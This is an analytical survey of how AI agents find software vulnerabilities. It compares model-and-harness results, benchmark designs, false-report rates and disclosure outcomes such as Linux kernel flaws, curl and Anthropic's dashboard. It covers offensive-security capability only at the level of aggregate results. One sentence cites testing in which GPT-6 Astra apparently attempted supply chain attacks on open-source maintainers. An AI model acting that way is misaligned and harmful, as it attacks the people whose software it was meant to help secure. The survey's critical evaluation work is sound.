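*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, October 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind on a single program. It compares 24 combinations of model and harness on Conduit, the paper's codename for a program that companies use in production to pass requests between applications and AI models. Conduit's flaws weren't public at the time of testing. Each combination examined the same 150 or so source files twice.

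Every report went through several steps:

1. A pattern search picked out suspicious files, and the agent investigated them.
2. The same model reviewed its own reports in a separate session and dropped those it no longer believed.
3. The team matched the remaining reports to a common list of root causes, with models helping to settle unclear cases. Two reports that one fix would address counted once.
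4. A model from a different family reviewed each new entry against the source code.
5. The entry counted as confirmed only if a PoC worked on an isolated copy.

The 48 runs produced 265 confirmed security flaws and 511 ordinary bugs. The table shows a selection of the results, averaged over two runs.

| Model and harness | Security flaws per run | False-report rate | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
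| GLM-5.3, mini-SWE-agent | 121.0 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 95.0 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| MiniMax-M3, mini-SWE-agent | 69.5 | 34.5% | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, mini-SWE-agent | 50.0 | 5.5% | $0.50 |
| Gemma-4-31B, mini-SWE-agent | 21.0 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

The costs leave out steps 3 to 5, which a company would also have to pay for in some form.

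#### How much the runs overlapped

No combination found all 265 flaws. GLM-5.3 found the most, with 160 (60.4 percent) over its two runs. Thirty-eight flaws (14.3 percent) were each found by only one model. Cloudflare has also noticed in its own scanning that different models find different shares of the bugs in one target.

Runs of the same model also differed. For each model, Galea Curmi and Wilde divided the number of flaws found in both runs by the number found in either, and got between 0.35 and 0.83. Most models were near 0.5. Gemma had the 0.83, because its second run found all 19 flaws from its first plus four others. A team that scans its code only once is therefore likely to miss flaws that a second run of the same model would find.

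The 60.4 percent also illustrates the objection to open keys. If GLM-5.3 had been the only model in the study, its coverage would have been 100 percent. Further experiments on the same code and a second look at reports that models had rejected raised the confirmed total of flaws and bugs from 776 to 841, so even 48 runs hadn't found everything.

Ecologists have a way to estimate a total they can't count. They catch fish in a lake, mark and release them, catch a second sample, and see how many marked ones turn up. The fewer repeats, the more fish there must be. Applied to GLM-5.3's two runs, which found 127 and 115 flaws with 82 in common, the usual formula gives:

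Estimated total = 127 × 115 / 82 = about 178

But the study confirmed 265. The formula assumes that the two catches are independent and that every fish is equally easy to catch, but two runs of one model tend to miss the same flaws. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for fuzzing because the catches aren't independent and because it is often unclear whether two crashes are the same flaw. By contrast, *STADS* (2018) adapts ecologists' statistics to estimate how much more a fuzzing campaign would find if it continued. Such an estimate could help someone decide when to stop a particular agent, but it wouldn't show how much a different agent would find.

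#### What the false-report rate measures

A conventional false-positive rate divides false alarms by the number of safe places in the code, which nobody can count in a live program. Galea Curmi and Wilde use only the reports:

False-report rate = (rejected + unresolved + blocked) / (confirmed + rejected + unresolved + blocked)

A report is "blocked" if the team couldn't complete a proof for it. The rate is one minus precision, with every doubtful case counted as a false positive.

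The false-report rate covers only reports that survived the model's review of its own work, so a model that reviews itself strictly gets a lower rate. Galea Curmi and Wilde checked what this review had removed for 12 of the models. Of 1,232 reports that the models had explicitly rejected, 680 were correct. Many of these repeated a finding that the model had kept elsewhere, but the models still lost 455 real flaws and bugs while keeping 3,979. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which had the lowest false-report rate in the study, rejected more than a fifth of the real defects it had found. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly as low a rate and lost only about 2 percent.

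The later review also relies on models, which may share mistakes even when they come from different families. The working proof of concept is a stronger check, but it can't show whether a firewall or login page would block the attack in a real installation. Maintainers may regard some of the flaws as acceptable risks, and their feedback suggests that the models usually overstated severity.

#### Did more context help?

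In a second experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde tested four models with a minimal prompt and with a detailed one that also included a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. They weighted each flaw by severity, from 5 points for critical to 2 for low. With the detailed prompt, the weighted total rose by 86 percent for Gemma-4-31B, the smallest model, and by only 2 percent for GPT-5.5, the frontier model in this experiment.

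That comparison changes the prompt and the context together. The study's appendix separates them, using unweighted counts of flaws per run:

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and call graph | Weighted change, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | +86% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 | +36% |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 | +20% |
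| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 | +2% |

The detailed prompt helped all four models. Adding the call graph helped only Gemma, and the other three found fewer flaws with it. The 86 percent gain therefore comes from the better prompt and the extra context together, and the prompt seems to account for more of it.

Even this breakdown doesn't isolate the effect of the call graph. The runs with the detailed prompt alone came from the first experiment, and for GLM-5.1 and Composer-2.5 they cost three to four times as much as the runs with the call graph. GLM-5.1's fall from 71.5 to 42.0 flaws may partly reflect less work in the call-graph runs. Its two call-graph runs also found 29 and 55 flaws, so chance could explain much of the fall.

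The team repeated the test on 21 C and C++ files from CyberGym, giving the models the right file but no description of the flaw. All four models found more of the known flaws with the detailed prompt and call graph than with the study's standard harness, which is encouraging, but each found only one or two more.

#### One codebase

Conduit is a single TypeScript program with an unusual job. Nearly half of its 265 flaws let an attacker bypass the program's own usage rules or make it send requests to a destination the attacker chose. A model good at finding those flaws would rank high here but might do much worse on an image library. The models also ran in different harnesses, so the ranking reflects the harnesses as well as the models. Galea Curmi and Wilde withhold the program's name because some flaws remain unpatched, which is responsible but prevents outsiders from checking the list.

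### Known flaws, traps and quiet files

Another way to avoid the unknown total is to measure recall only on flaws that somebody has already confirmed. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) does this with flaws reported at Airbnb through bug bounties, outside security tests and the company's own engineers. Given the code as it stood just before each of 49 fixes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 69 percent of the flaws, with a 95 percent interval of 56 to 81 percent. This estimates how well the model finds the kinds of flaw that these sources already find. An agent could raise its recall by reporting everything that looks suspicious, so precision needs a separate test.

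*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) uses 26 small, deliberately vulnerable Python applications with 676 labelled flaws and 120 traps, which are pieces of code that look dangerous but aren't. Flagging a trap counts as a false positive. In one trap, a login function passes a user's text to a database query, but the library it uses makes the text harmless.

Traps are useful because a person has established the right answer for each one. However, RealVuln also counts any report that matches nothing in the key as false, and these reports far outnumber the traps. Kolega.Dev, a specialised scanner, found 80.9 percent of the flaws with a precision of 38.8 percent, which means about 547 correct reports and 860 false ones. At most 120 of the false ones can be traps, so at least 740 were reports that nobody had labelled either way. Some may be real flaws that the labellers missed, while others may be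 duplicates or point more than ten lines from the right place.

The winner on RealVuln depends on how much a missed flaw matters compared with a false alarm. F1 weights precision and recall equally. Pellew and Raza prefer F3, which gives recall nine times the weight:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 0.388 | 0.809 | 52.4 | 73.0 |
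| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.785 | 0.498 | 60.9 | 51.7 |

Pellew and Raza make Kolega.Dev, which wins by 21 points on F3, the measure they chose, but loses by more than 8 on the usual one. They disclose this and have published their labels, results and scoring code. Their argument for F3 is reasonable for a bank that can check every report, but a volunteer maintainer may prefer a tool whose reports are usually correct.

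The security company depthfirst tests detection and validation separately, according to its *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026). The detection task measures recall on 910 known flaws in 253 examples, some of which span several code repositories. The validation task measures precision on 27 of those examples. depthfirst found that the more powerful models generally had higher recall and lower precision, because they kept searching and reported more. Gemini 3.6 Flash tended to stop after one or two ideas and was more often right, a difference that a combined score would have hidden.

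To measure precision, depthfirst needs code in which it knows all the flaws. It uses files in popular projects where someone fixed a flaw and nobody reported another for at least nine months. Any finding in such a file other than the fixed flaw counts as false, and findings elsewhere don't count. The company used public records to estimate the chance that a file with no new reports still contains a flaw. For popular projects, the estimate falls below 2 percent after about 500 days.

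That figure depends heavily on the assumed 10 percent chance that the file had another flaw to begin with, which depthfirst acknowledges it can't measure. If the starting chance were 20 percent, the same records would give an estimate of about 13 percent instead of 2 percent. The company correctly says that the starting value doesn't affect the direction of the result, but precision depends on the actual level.

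Its researchers also checked every unexpected finding from the first few agents by hand, and the corrections changed precision by less than 5 percent. This is better evidence than the estimate, but it covers only what those agents reported. A later agent could still lose points for correctly reporting a subtler flaw in a file with no known flaws.

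## What have agents found in software in use?

AI agents have found thousands of real flaws in widely used software, and maintainers have patched at least several hundred of them. Published totals vary from 18 to nearly 38,000, largely because they count different things.

### From candidate to installed patch

A campaign's results pass through six stages, and the number usually shrinks at each one.

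1. Candidates are everything the agent flagged.
2. Confirmed flaws are the candidates that somebody has reproduced or checked.
3. Distinct flaws are what remains after somebody has merged the duplicates.
4. Accepted reports are those that the maintainers agree describe a security flaw.
5. Released patches are fixes that the maintainers have published.
6. Installed patches are fixes that run on users' machines, and only these protect anyone.

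Four well-documented searches stop at different stages. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a search of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results of the competition's final. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source projects. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) goes through one AI scanner's findings in curl, the file-transfer tool whose development he leads.

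| Search | Headline figure | Where that figure stops |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Linux kernel | 948 flaws | Distinct flaws with a working demonstration and a drafted patch |
| AI Cyber Challenge | 18 real flaws | Distinct flaws, with disclosure to maintainers under way |
| Anthropic's programme | 5,087 flaws | Reports sent to maintainers |
| OSS-Scanner on curl | 5 of 45 findings | Vulnerabilities that the maintainers accepted |

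Anthropic also counts replies and patches. None of the four headline figures is a count of released patches, let alone installed ones.

### Why so few reports have led to a patch

Anthropic's figures cover the most stages. Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* recorded what the dashboard showed in May, so the May and November figures can be compared.

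| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 94.2 percent of them real. At that rate, the full list would contain about 35,800 real flaws. But the firms had reviewed only a sixth of the list, and the programme prioritises findings that look severe, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

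The rate is also defined generously. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to repair, perhaps because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

The 5,087 reports are less certain than the 6,009 confirmed findings. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports (63 percent) to maintainers without the outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and it warns that these may include false positives. In November it lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its other findings, so some maintainers had presumably received the same flaw twice.

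Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports. A reply can be a rejection, and the dashboard doesn't show how many reports were accepted.

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6 percent in May to 12 percent in November. A flaw without a patch may still be real and serious, because maintainers need time to respond and Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws between those dates, some only days before the November count. A better measure would count how many of the flaws reported in one month had patches three months later.

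Anthropic blames the delay on a shortage of people to check, report and repair the flaws. According to the news site Techzine, some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly, which supports this explanation, though the explanation also suits the company.

They also seem to patch the worst flaws first. By late May, they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity (14 percent) and 22 of the other 1,066 (2 percent).

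Claude's severity ratings were often too high. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but kept the high or critical rating for only 1,094, so they downgraded almost a third of the real flaws. Feedback from Conduit's maintainers also suggested that Claude's ratings were too high.

Outsiders have found the programme hard to check. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought it strange that almost none of the flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. In June, the security company VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories but listed only 27 fixed flaws in its public ledger. The ledger also lacked the one CVE named in Anthropic's first announcement, though the November version of the dashboard lists it. Anthropic withholds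 identifiers until an agreed period of secrecy ends, which could explain much of the gap.

The ledger holds a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each finding. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check whether they match the hash. A match shows that nobody has changed the finding since the hash appeared, but not that the flaw is real.

### 948 flaws in the Linux kernel

*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents reproduced 1,724 kernel flaws and built working attacks for 948 of them. All 948 are local privilege escalations, which take an attacker from an ordinary account to full control.

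The run cost $1.2 million in model fees, which Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts at about $1,280 per flaw. Dividing the fees among all 1,724 reproduced flaws gives about $700 each. Neither figure includes the time people spend reviewing the patches, reporting the flaws and merging the fixes.

OpenAI writes that its system "generated patches" for the 948 flaws, and Leong notes that people still had to review them. Some press coverage nevertheless describes the flaws as already fixed. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026) is *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, and Leong's article also uses "found and fixed". OpenAI says that maintainers are moving quickly to patch the flaws, but 948 is not the number they have patched.

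Fadilpašić adds that people were publicly discussing a third of the flaws. If those discussions began independently of OpenAI's run, the run found roughly 630 flaws that weren't already public.

The kernel's maintainers have commented on AI reports in general, though their comments neither confirm nor dispute OpenAI's total. In 2025, they complained about invented flaws. In LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025), Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, put the number of AI-hallucinated reports at about one a week. By May 2026, the problem was repeated reports of real bugs. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called the private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Reporters couldn't see what others had already sent, so maintainers spent their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes from weeks earlier, according to Tom's Hardware.

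Torvalds argued that a bug one person finds with AI is not really secret, because others will find it too. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes new rules for Linux 7.4 that follow the same reasoning. AI-found bugs go through the public process, with no embargo (a period of secrecy while somebody prepares a fix). *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) explains that agents find the same bugs so quickly that secrecy only delays the repair. The drawback is that attackers can also read the reports. Under the rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, an issue that nobody can reproduce is not a security bug.

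CVE counts are a poor measure of what agents have found in the Linux kernel. The number per release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000, but most of these CVEs are low-priority or affect obsolete code, as TechSpot reports. The kernel's CVE team is deliberately cautious and assigns an identifier to almost any bug that might be exploitable, because the risk often isn't clear when the bug is fixed. A participant quotes this policy in the forum discussion *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*.

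Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, assessed all 481 kernel CVEs from the first weeks of July and concluded that, in general, none called for an emergency patch, though a few were urgent for particular kinds of installation. OpenAI's 948 working attacks require the attacker to already have an account on the machine, so they are much more serious on a shared server than on a laptop with one user.

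The pressure on the kernel's developers may be easing. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Torvalds saw signs in November that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked. A report that arrives with a usable fix also takes less of a maintainer's time. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* notes that AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in BPF, one part of the kernel.

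### Planted and real flaws in DARPA's final

The seven teams' systems in the AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). These are combined totals, so a single system would have found fewer. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. Its article still says the teams patched 68 percent of the flaws they identified, but 43 is 68 percent of the 63 planted flaws and 80 percent of the 54 identified.

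The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java. The maintainers had independently found and patched one of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues explain that eight of the 48 scored challenges contained no planted flaw and were included only so that the systems could look for unknown ones. Inputs that triggered real flaws earned no points, so the teams had little reason to design their systems to find them, and the count of 18 may understate how many the systems could find.

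DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that all 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs, and that three of them came without an input that demonstrated the flaw. The total number of confirmed real flaws from the competition has since grown to 27, according to OpenSSF, with two outside organisations handling verification and disclosure. OpenSSF also reports that FuzzingBrain, one of the seven systems, has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects.

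DARPA's figure of $152 is the average cost of a successful submission, not the cost of finding a flaw. Successful submissions included patches and assessments of other tools' warnings, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total and found 72 distinct flaws, planted and real. That is about $5,000 per flaw, although the money also paid for the patches.

### What curl's maintainers received

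curl has published unusually detailed accounts of AI reports from the receiving end. In late 2025, the project closed its paid bug bounty, which had led to 81 discoveries over seven years, because poor AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its small team. Yet some of the AI findings from the same period were good. The security company AISLE counts 29 valid findings from its own tool in the months before the closure, five of which received CVE identifiers.

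A few months later, the poor reports had mostly stopped. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the team was receiving reports at about double the 2025 rate and confirming 15 to 16 percent of them as vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than in 2024. Almost every report now involved AI.

The reports improved, but the maintainers' workload did not fall. By May the team was getting more than one report a day, and Willison (2026) quotes a post in which Stenberg described a level of pressure he had never experienced before. At one report a day and a confirmation rate of 15 percent, the maintainers find about one real vulnerability a week and read six other reports in the same time. A detailed, plausible report about an ordinary bug also takes longer to judge than one that is obviously made up.

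The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers caught up on features and documentation, and paying customers didn't complain. He doesn't yet know whether attackers benefited, but he would be surprised if they had. Findings resumed afterwards, and the October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. One was rated high severity, only the third with that rating since 2021.

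OSS-Scanner's results on curl show how much depends on the word "valid".

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

About 91 percent of the scanner's findings were real bugs, but only 11 percent were vulnerabilities. Stenberg considered the reports high quality, and a maintainer who wants to improve the code would probably agree. The repair proposed in the wrong finding would have introduced the flaw that the finding described.

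The 11 percent and Anthropic's 94.2 percent therefore measure different things. curl's maintainers decided what counted as a vulnerability in their own program, while the firms that Anthropic hired decided whether each flaw was real, even if the maintainers would never fix it. Even when an expert reviews findings before reporting them, maintainers may count only some of them as vulnerabilities. A security engineer from the company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026, the curl team was by then treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

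Laboratories have started to take on more of the checking. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme with Trail of Bits in which security engineers review findings first and help to write the patches. Even with that help, participants in the programme spent two months working with the maintainers of the programming language PHP and several companies to coordinate the response to critical flaws in PHP, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 21.

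### From patch to installation

A patch protects a computer only once it is installed, and health care organisations take 491 days on average to patch software, according to an official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. Some suppliers are trying to shorten the wait. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week cycle for its stable updates because AI was finding so many bugs.

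Stenberg gives an example of why even careful users fall behind on updates. A large American power company found a copy of curl's library with known vulnerabilities on a Windows machine and asked the curl team to update it. The team had already fixed the flaws but couldn't update that copy, because thousands of applications include their own copy of the library and only whoever built a particular copy can safely replace it. The company had to identify the program that included the copy and get the update from its maker.

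### How many flaws would have come to light anyway?

Reports of discoveries rarely compare agents with human experts or ordinary fuzzers given the same code, time and money. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell what the agents added. OpenAI says that stronger models found more kernel flaws, but this only compares models with each other.

There are signs that someone else would soon have found some of the flaws. The security company Wiz independently found both of the PHP flaws, the maintainers of one project fixed a flaw before the DARPA finalists did, and the kernel's developers keep receiving reports of the same bugs from different people. Many of those other finders also used AI, so the overlap is little evidence of what people would have found without it.

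Unsuccessful searches are even harder to account for, because a company has little reason to announce that its agent found nothing. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects by May and had reported flaws in 281. The remaining projects may have had no flaws that Claude could find, or Claude's findings may still have been waiting for review. Without knowing which, nobody can work out how often a search succeeds.

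The organisation that runs a search usually also chooses the target. DARPA's final is a partial exception, since the organisers picked the programs and gave every team the same budget. Its systems found 18 real flaws in 54 million lines of code, while OpenAI's agents found 948 in a kernel of about 40 million lines, roughly 70 times as many per line. Very little of that difference can be confidently attributed to the agents. OpenAI's models were 15 months newer, and it spent over three times as much. It also chose its own target and was looking for real flaws, whereas the DARPA teams did not earn their points from real flaws and had to demonstrate each one through test programs built for fuzzing.

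## Do benchmark scores predict discoveries outside the benchmark?

If benchmark scores predict discoveries, a higher-scoring model should find more unknown flaws than a lower-scoring one when both search the same programs with the same harness and budget. The few existing comparisons support this for models far apart in ability and for flaws like those in the benchmark. They give little reason to expect that a lead of a few points predicts more discoveries, or that a ranking on one kind of software will hold on another.

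### CyberGym's search of 431 projects

The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran two of the models from their CyberGym benchmark on current software. The agents searched the newest versions of 431 OSS-Fuzz projects, using 1,748 test programs and no description of any flaw. The team confirmed the findings by hand.

| Model and reasoning setting | CyberGym score | Unreported flaws found |
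|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high | 22.0% | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 7 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 7.7% | not tested |

GPT-5's lead in the search is unlikely to be luck. Both models found four of the same flaws. GPT-5 found 18 others that GPT-4.1 missed, and GPT-4.1 found 3 that GPT-5 missed. If the models were equally good and each of those 21 flaws were an independent coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 700 searches.

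Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is "a reliable proxy for agents' real-world cybersecurity capabilities". Two models are weak evidence for this because they give only one comparison. If CyberGym scores were unrelated to finding new flaws, ranking the two models by score and by new flaws found would still give the same order half the time. The rankings would match by chance one time in six with three models and one time in 24 with four, so the search for new flaws needed at least four models for a perfect match to meet the usual standard of one in 20.

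The predicted winner also depends on the reasoning setting. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5's high setting in the search because it had done best on the suite. GPT-5's minimal setting scored lower than GPT-4.1, so a prediction based on that setting would have favoured GPT-4.1.

The search was also very similar to the benchmark, because CyberGym's cases come from OSS-Fuzz too and the agents were looking for the same kinds of memory error with the same sanitizers. The result suggests that skill at reproducing old flaws carries over to finding new ones of the same kind. This still matters because fuzzers had been testing these projects continuously, yet the nine unreported flaws that agents found by accident during the reproduction tasks had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

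A CyberGym score can't predict how many flaws an agent will find. GPT-5 found about one flaw for every 80 test programs, and nobody knows how many it missed. By the time the CyberGym paper came out, maintainers had patched 10 of the team's 34 previously unreported flaws, and four had CVE identifiers.

### Newer models against older ones

OpenAI reports from its kernel search, which produced 948 working attacks, that stronger models found more flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives another comparison. Its FrontierCyber suite asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and these are the success rates:

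| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra had also beaten GPT-5.6 Sol on known flaws, in both the original ExploitBench and OpenAI's newer version. Results on known flaws correctly predicted which model would do better on FrontierCyber, but predicted the size of its lead poorly. Astra's score was about 1.3 times GPT-5.6 Sol's on the original ExploitBench, seven times on the newer version, and between two and four and a half times on the three FrontierCyber levels that either model could solve.

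The difficulty labels did not predict the models' performance well either. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Some of this may be chance, but the challenges people expect to be hard may also differ from the ones that are hard for models.

A weakness of these comparisons is that the newer model won each time, GPT-5 over GPT-4.1 and Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's newer models have usually been better at most things, so a general coding test or the release dates alone would probably have predicted the same winners. A security suite is useful as a predictor only if it adds information beyond these, for example by predicting which of two models released by different companies in the same month will do better.

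Finding flaws is also a different skill from exploiting them. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to build working attacks from flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Opus 4.6 could evidently find flaws that it could hardly ever exploit, so a score for finding flaws would have been a bad guide to its ability to attack.

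### How CyberGym ran out of room

A suite can rank models only while some of them fail tasks that others pass. The best score on CyberGym in 2025 was 22.0 percent, which left plenty of room for better models to score higher. Agents that year solved only about a tenth of the tasks whose recorded proof of concept was longer than 100 bytes, and those tasks make up 65.7 percent of the suite.

By mid-2026, single models were scoring above 80 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* gives OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.5 and for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for approved defenders:

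| Suite | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Gain in points | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | 3.8 | 21% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | 6.7 | 18% |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.55 | 18% |

GPT-5.5-Cyber removed about a fifth of the remaining failures on all three suites, so the improvement may have been much the same on each, even though the gain in points was more than three times as large on ExploitGym as on CyberGym. Some of the improvement may be due to GPT-5.5-Cyber refusing fewer requests. Counting failures instead of successes is a sensible way to read scores near the maximum, provided that the remaining failures are the agent's fault.

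In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst describes a "noisy practical ceiling" on CyberGym scores. It traced some failures to mismatched crash records and to descriptions that did not fit the patch. It warns that a difference between scores of 90 and 95 percent may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security skills.

TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* reproduces the leaderboard as of August 2026. The company's own system is first with 97.0 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol has 84.5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 83.8. At 97 percent, TrendAI's system failed about 45 tasks. Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 338 of CyberGym's tasks, so unless the materials had changed, the system must have passed at least 290 of those tasks. Many of its answers may still have triggered the right flaw, but passing a task is weak evidence of skill if the description or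 the patch is wrong.

TrendAI's system combines seven models with a store of techniques and working inputs from earlier tasks, which it reuses on related ones. The company reached 97 percent over 60 rounds of development, apparently on the benchmark's own tasks. As a prediction of how the system would do on an unfamiliar project, that figure is closer to a training score than to a test score. About 30 percent of the successful inputs came from fuzzing and other conventional methods, without any call to a language model. The system is still a real engineering achievement, and a company could well want it.

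Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, so that benchmark, too, can't measure improvement beyond Astra. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra also found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems without human help. A later model could find twice as many without scoring higher on ExploitBench.

### One model, seven suites

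GPT-5.6 Sol has results on enough suites to show how far they can differ.

| Suite | What the agent has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a described memory flaw | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit a known browser flaw, given the patch | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working attack | 30.3% |
| FrontierCyber, easy level | Find an unknown flaw in a real system | 14% |
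| BB Arena | Complete an attack on a private web application without its source code | 12 of 100 |
| CatastropheBench | Find and exploit an unknown flaw in major software | 0 of 19 |
| Zero Energy | Take control of a hardened simulated network | None in any attempt |

CatastropheBench lists the model only as GPT-5.6. The harnesses, budgets and scoring rules all differ, so the gaps between rows aren't precise. Still, the results mostly fall as the agent gets less information and has to complete more of the attack. Judged by a single row, GPT-5.6 Sol could seem anything from harmless (the last row) to close to mastering the field (the first).

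#### BB Arena's different order

On BB Arena, Claude Opus 5 solved the most private labs, 22 of 100, followed by Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. GLM-5.3 solved only 8, although it had passed 85.3 percent of CyberGym.

GPT-6 Sol ranks second of 48 entries on CyberBench but 18th of 20 on BB Arena, where it solved five labs. BB Arena recorded no safety refusals for it, but it spent about six minutes on each lab, while the three leaders spent about 24. It may have given up early on labs it could have solved.

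Of the two MiMo models, Flash slightly outscored Pro on Xiaomi's modified CyberGym, after training on very similar tasks, but on BB Arena Pro solved 12 labs and Flash solved 6. These numbers are too small to prove much, though Pro also led on Xiaomi's three other security suites.

A more direct test of the claim is to compare BB Arena with the Conduit study, in which models searched for unknown flaws in a program that companies use. Three models appear in both.

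| Model | Confirmed security flaws per run on Conduit | BB Arena labs solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121.0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 22 |

The order is reversed, even with credit for partial progress on BB Arena, where Claude Opus 5 proved 178 of the 400 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 129 and GLM-5.3 proved 115.

Three models would come out in reverse order by chance one time in six, and the difference between 8 and 12 labs could easily be luck. The tasks were also very different, since agents on Conduit read source code and earned credit for each additional flaw, while agents on BB Arena had to work from outside and complete one attack. GLM-5.3 may be better at searching widely and Claude Opus 5 at completing an attack. The models also used different harnesses on Conduit. Still, a company that used BB Arena scores to choose one of these three models for a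 code review would have picked the one that found the fewest flaws on Conduit.

#### CatastropheBench's zero

ZeroPath's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026) describes a suite whose main tasks have no known answers. An agent receives the source code of a widely used product and has to find a flaw that lets it run code of its choosing on an isolated copy. The seven current targets include the Firefox browser, the nginx web server and the MySQL database. ZeroPath added versions from 2010 and 2015, which it expected to be easier.

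The grader runs the agent's attack on fresh copies of two builds of the target. An attack that works on only one gets half credit. ZeroPath also included two deliberately vulnerable programs to confirm that the grader can register a success.

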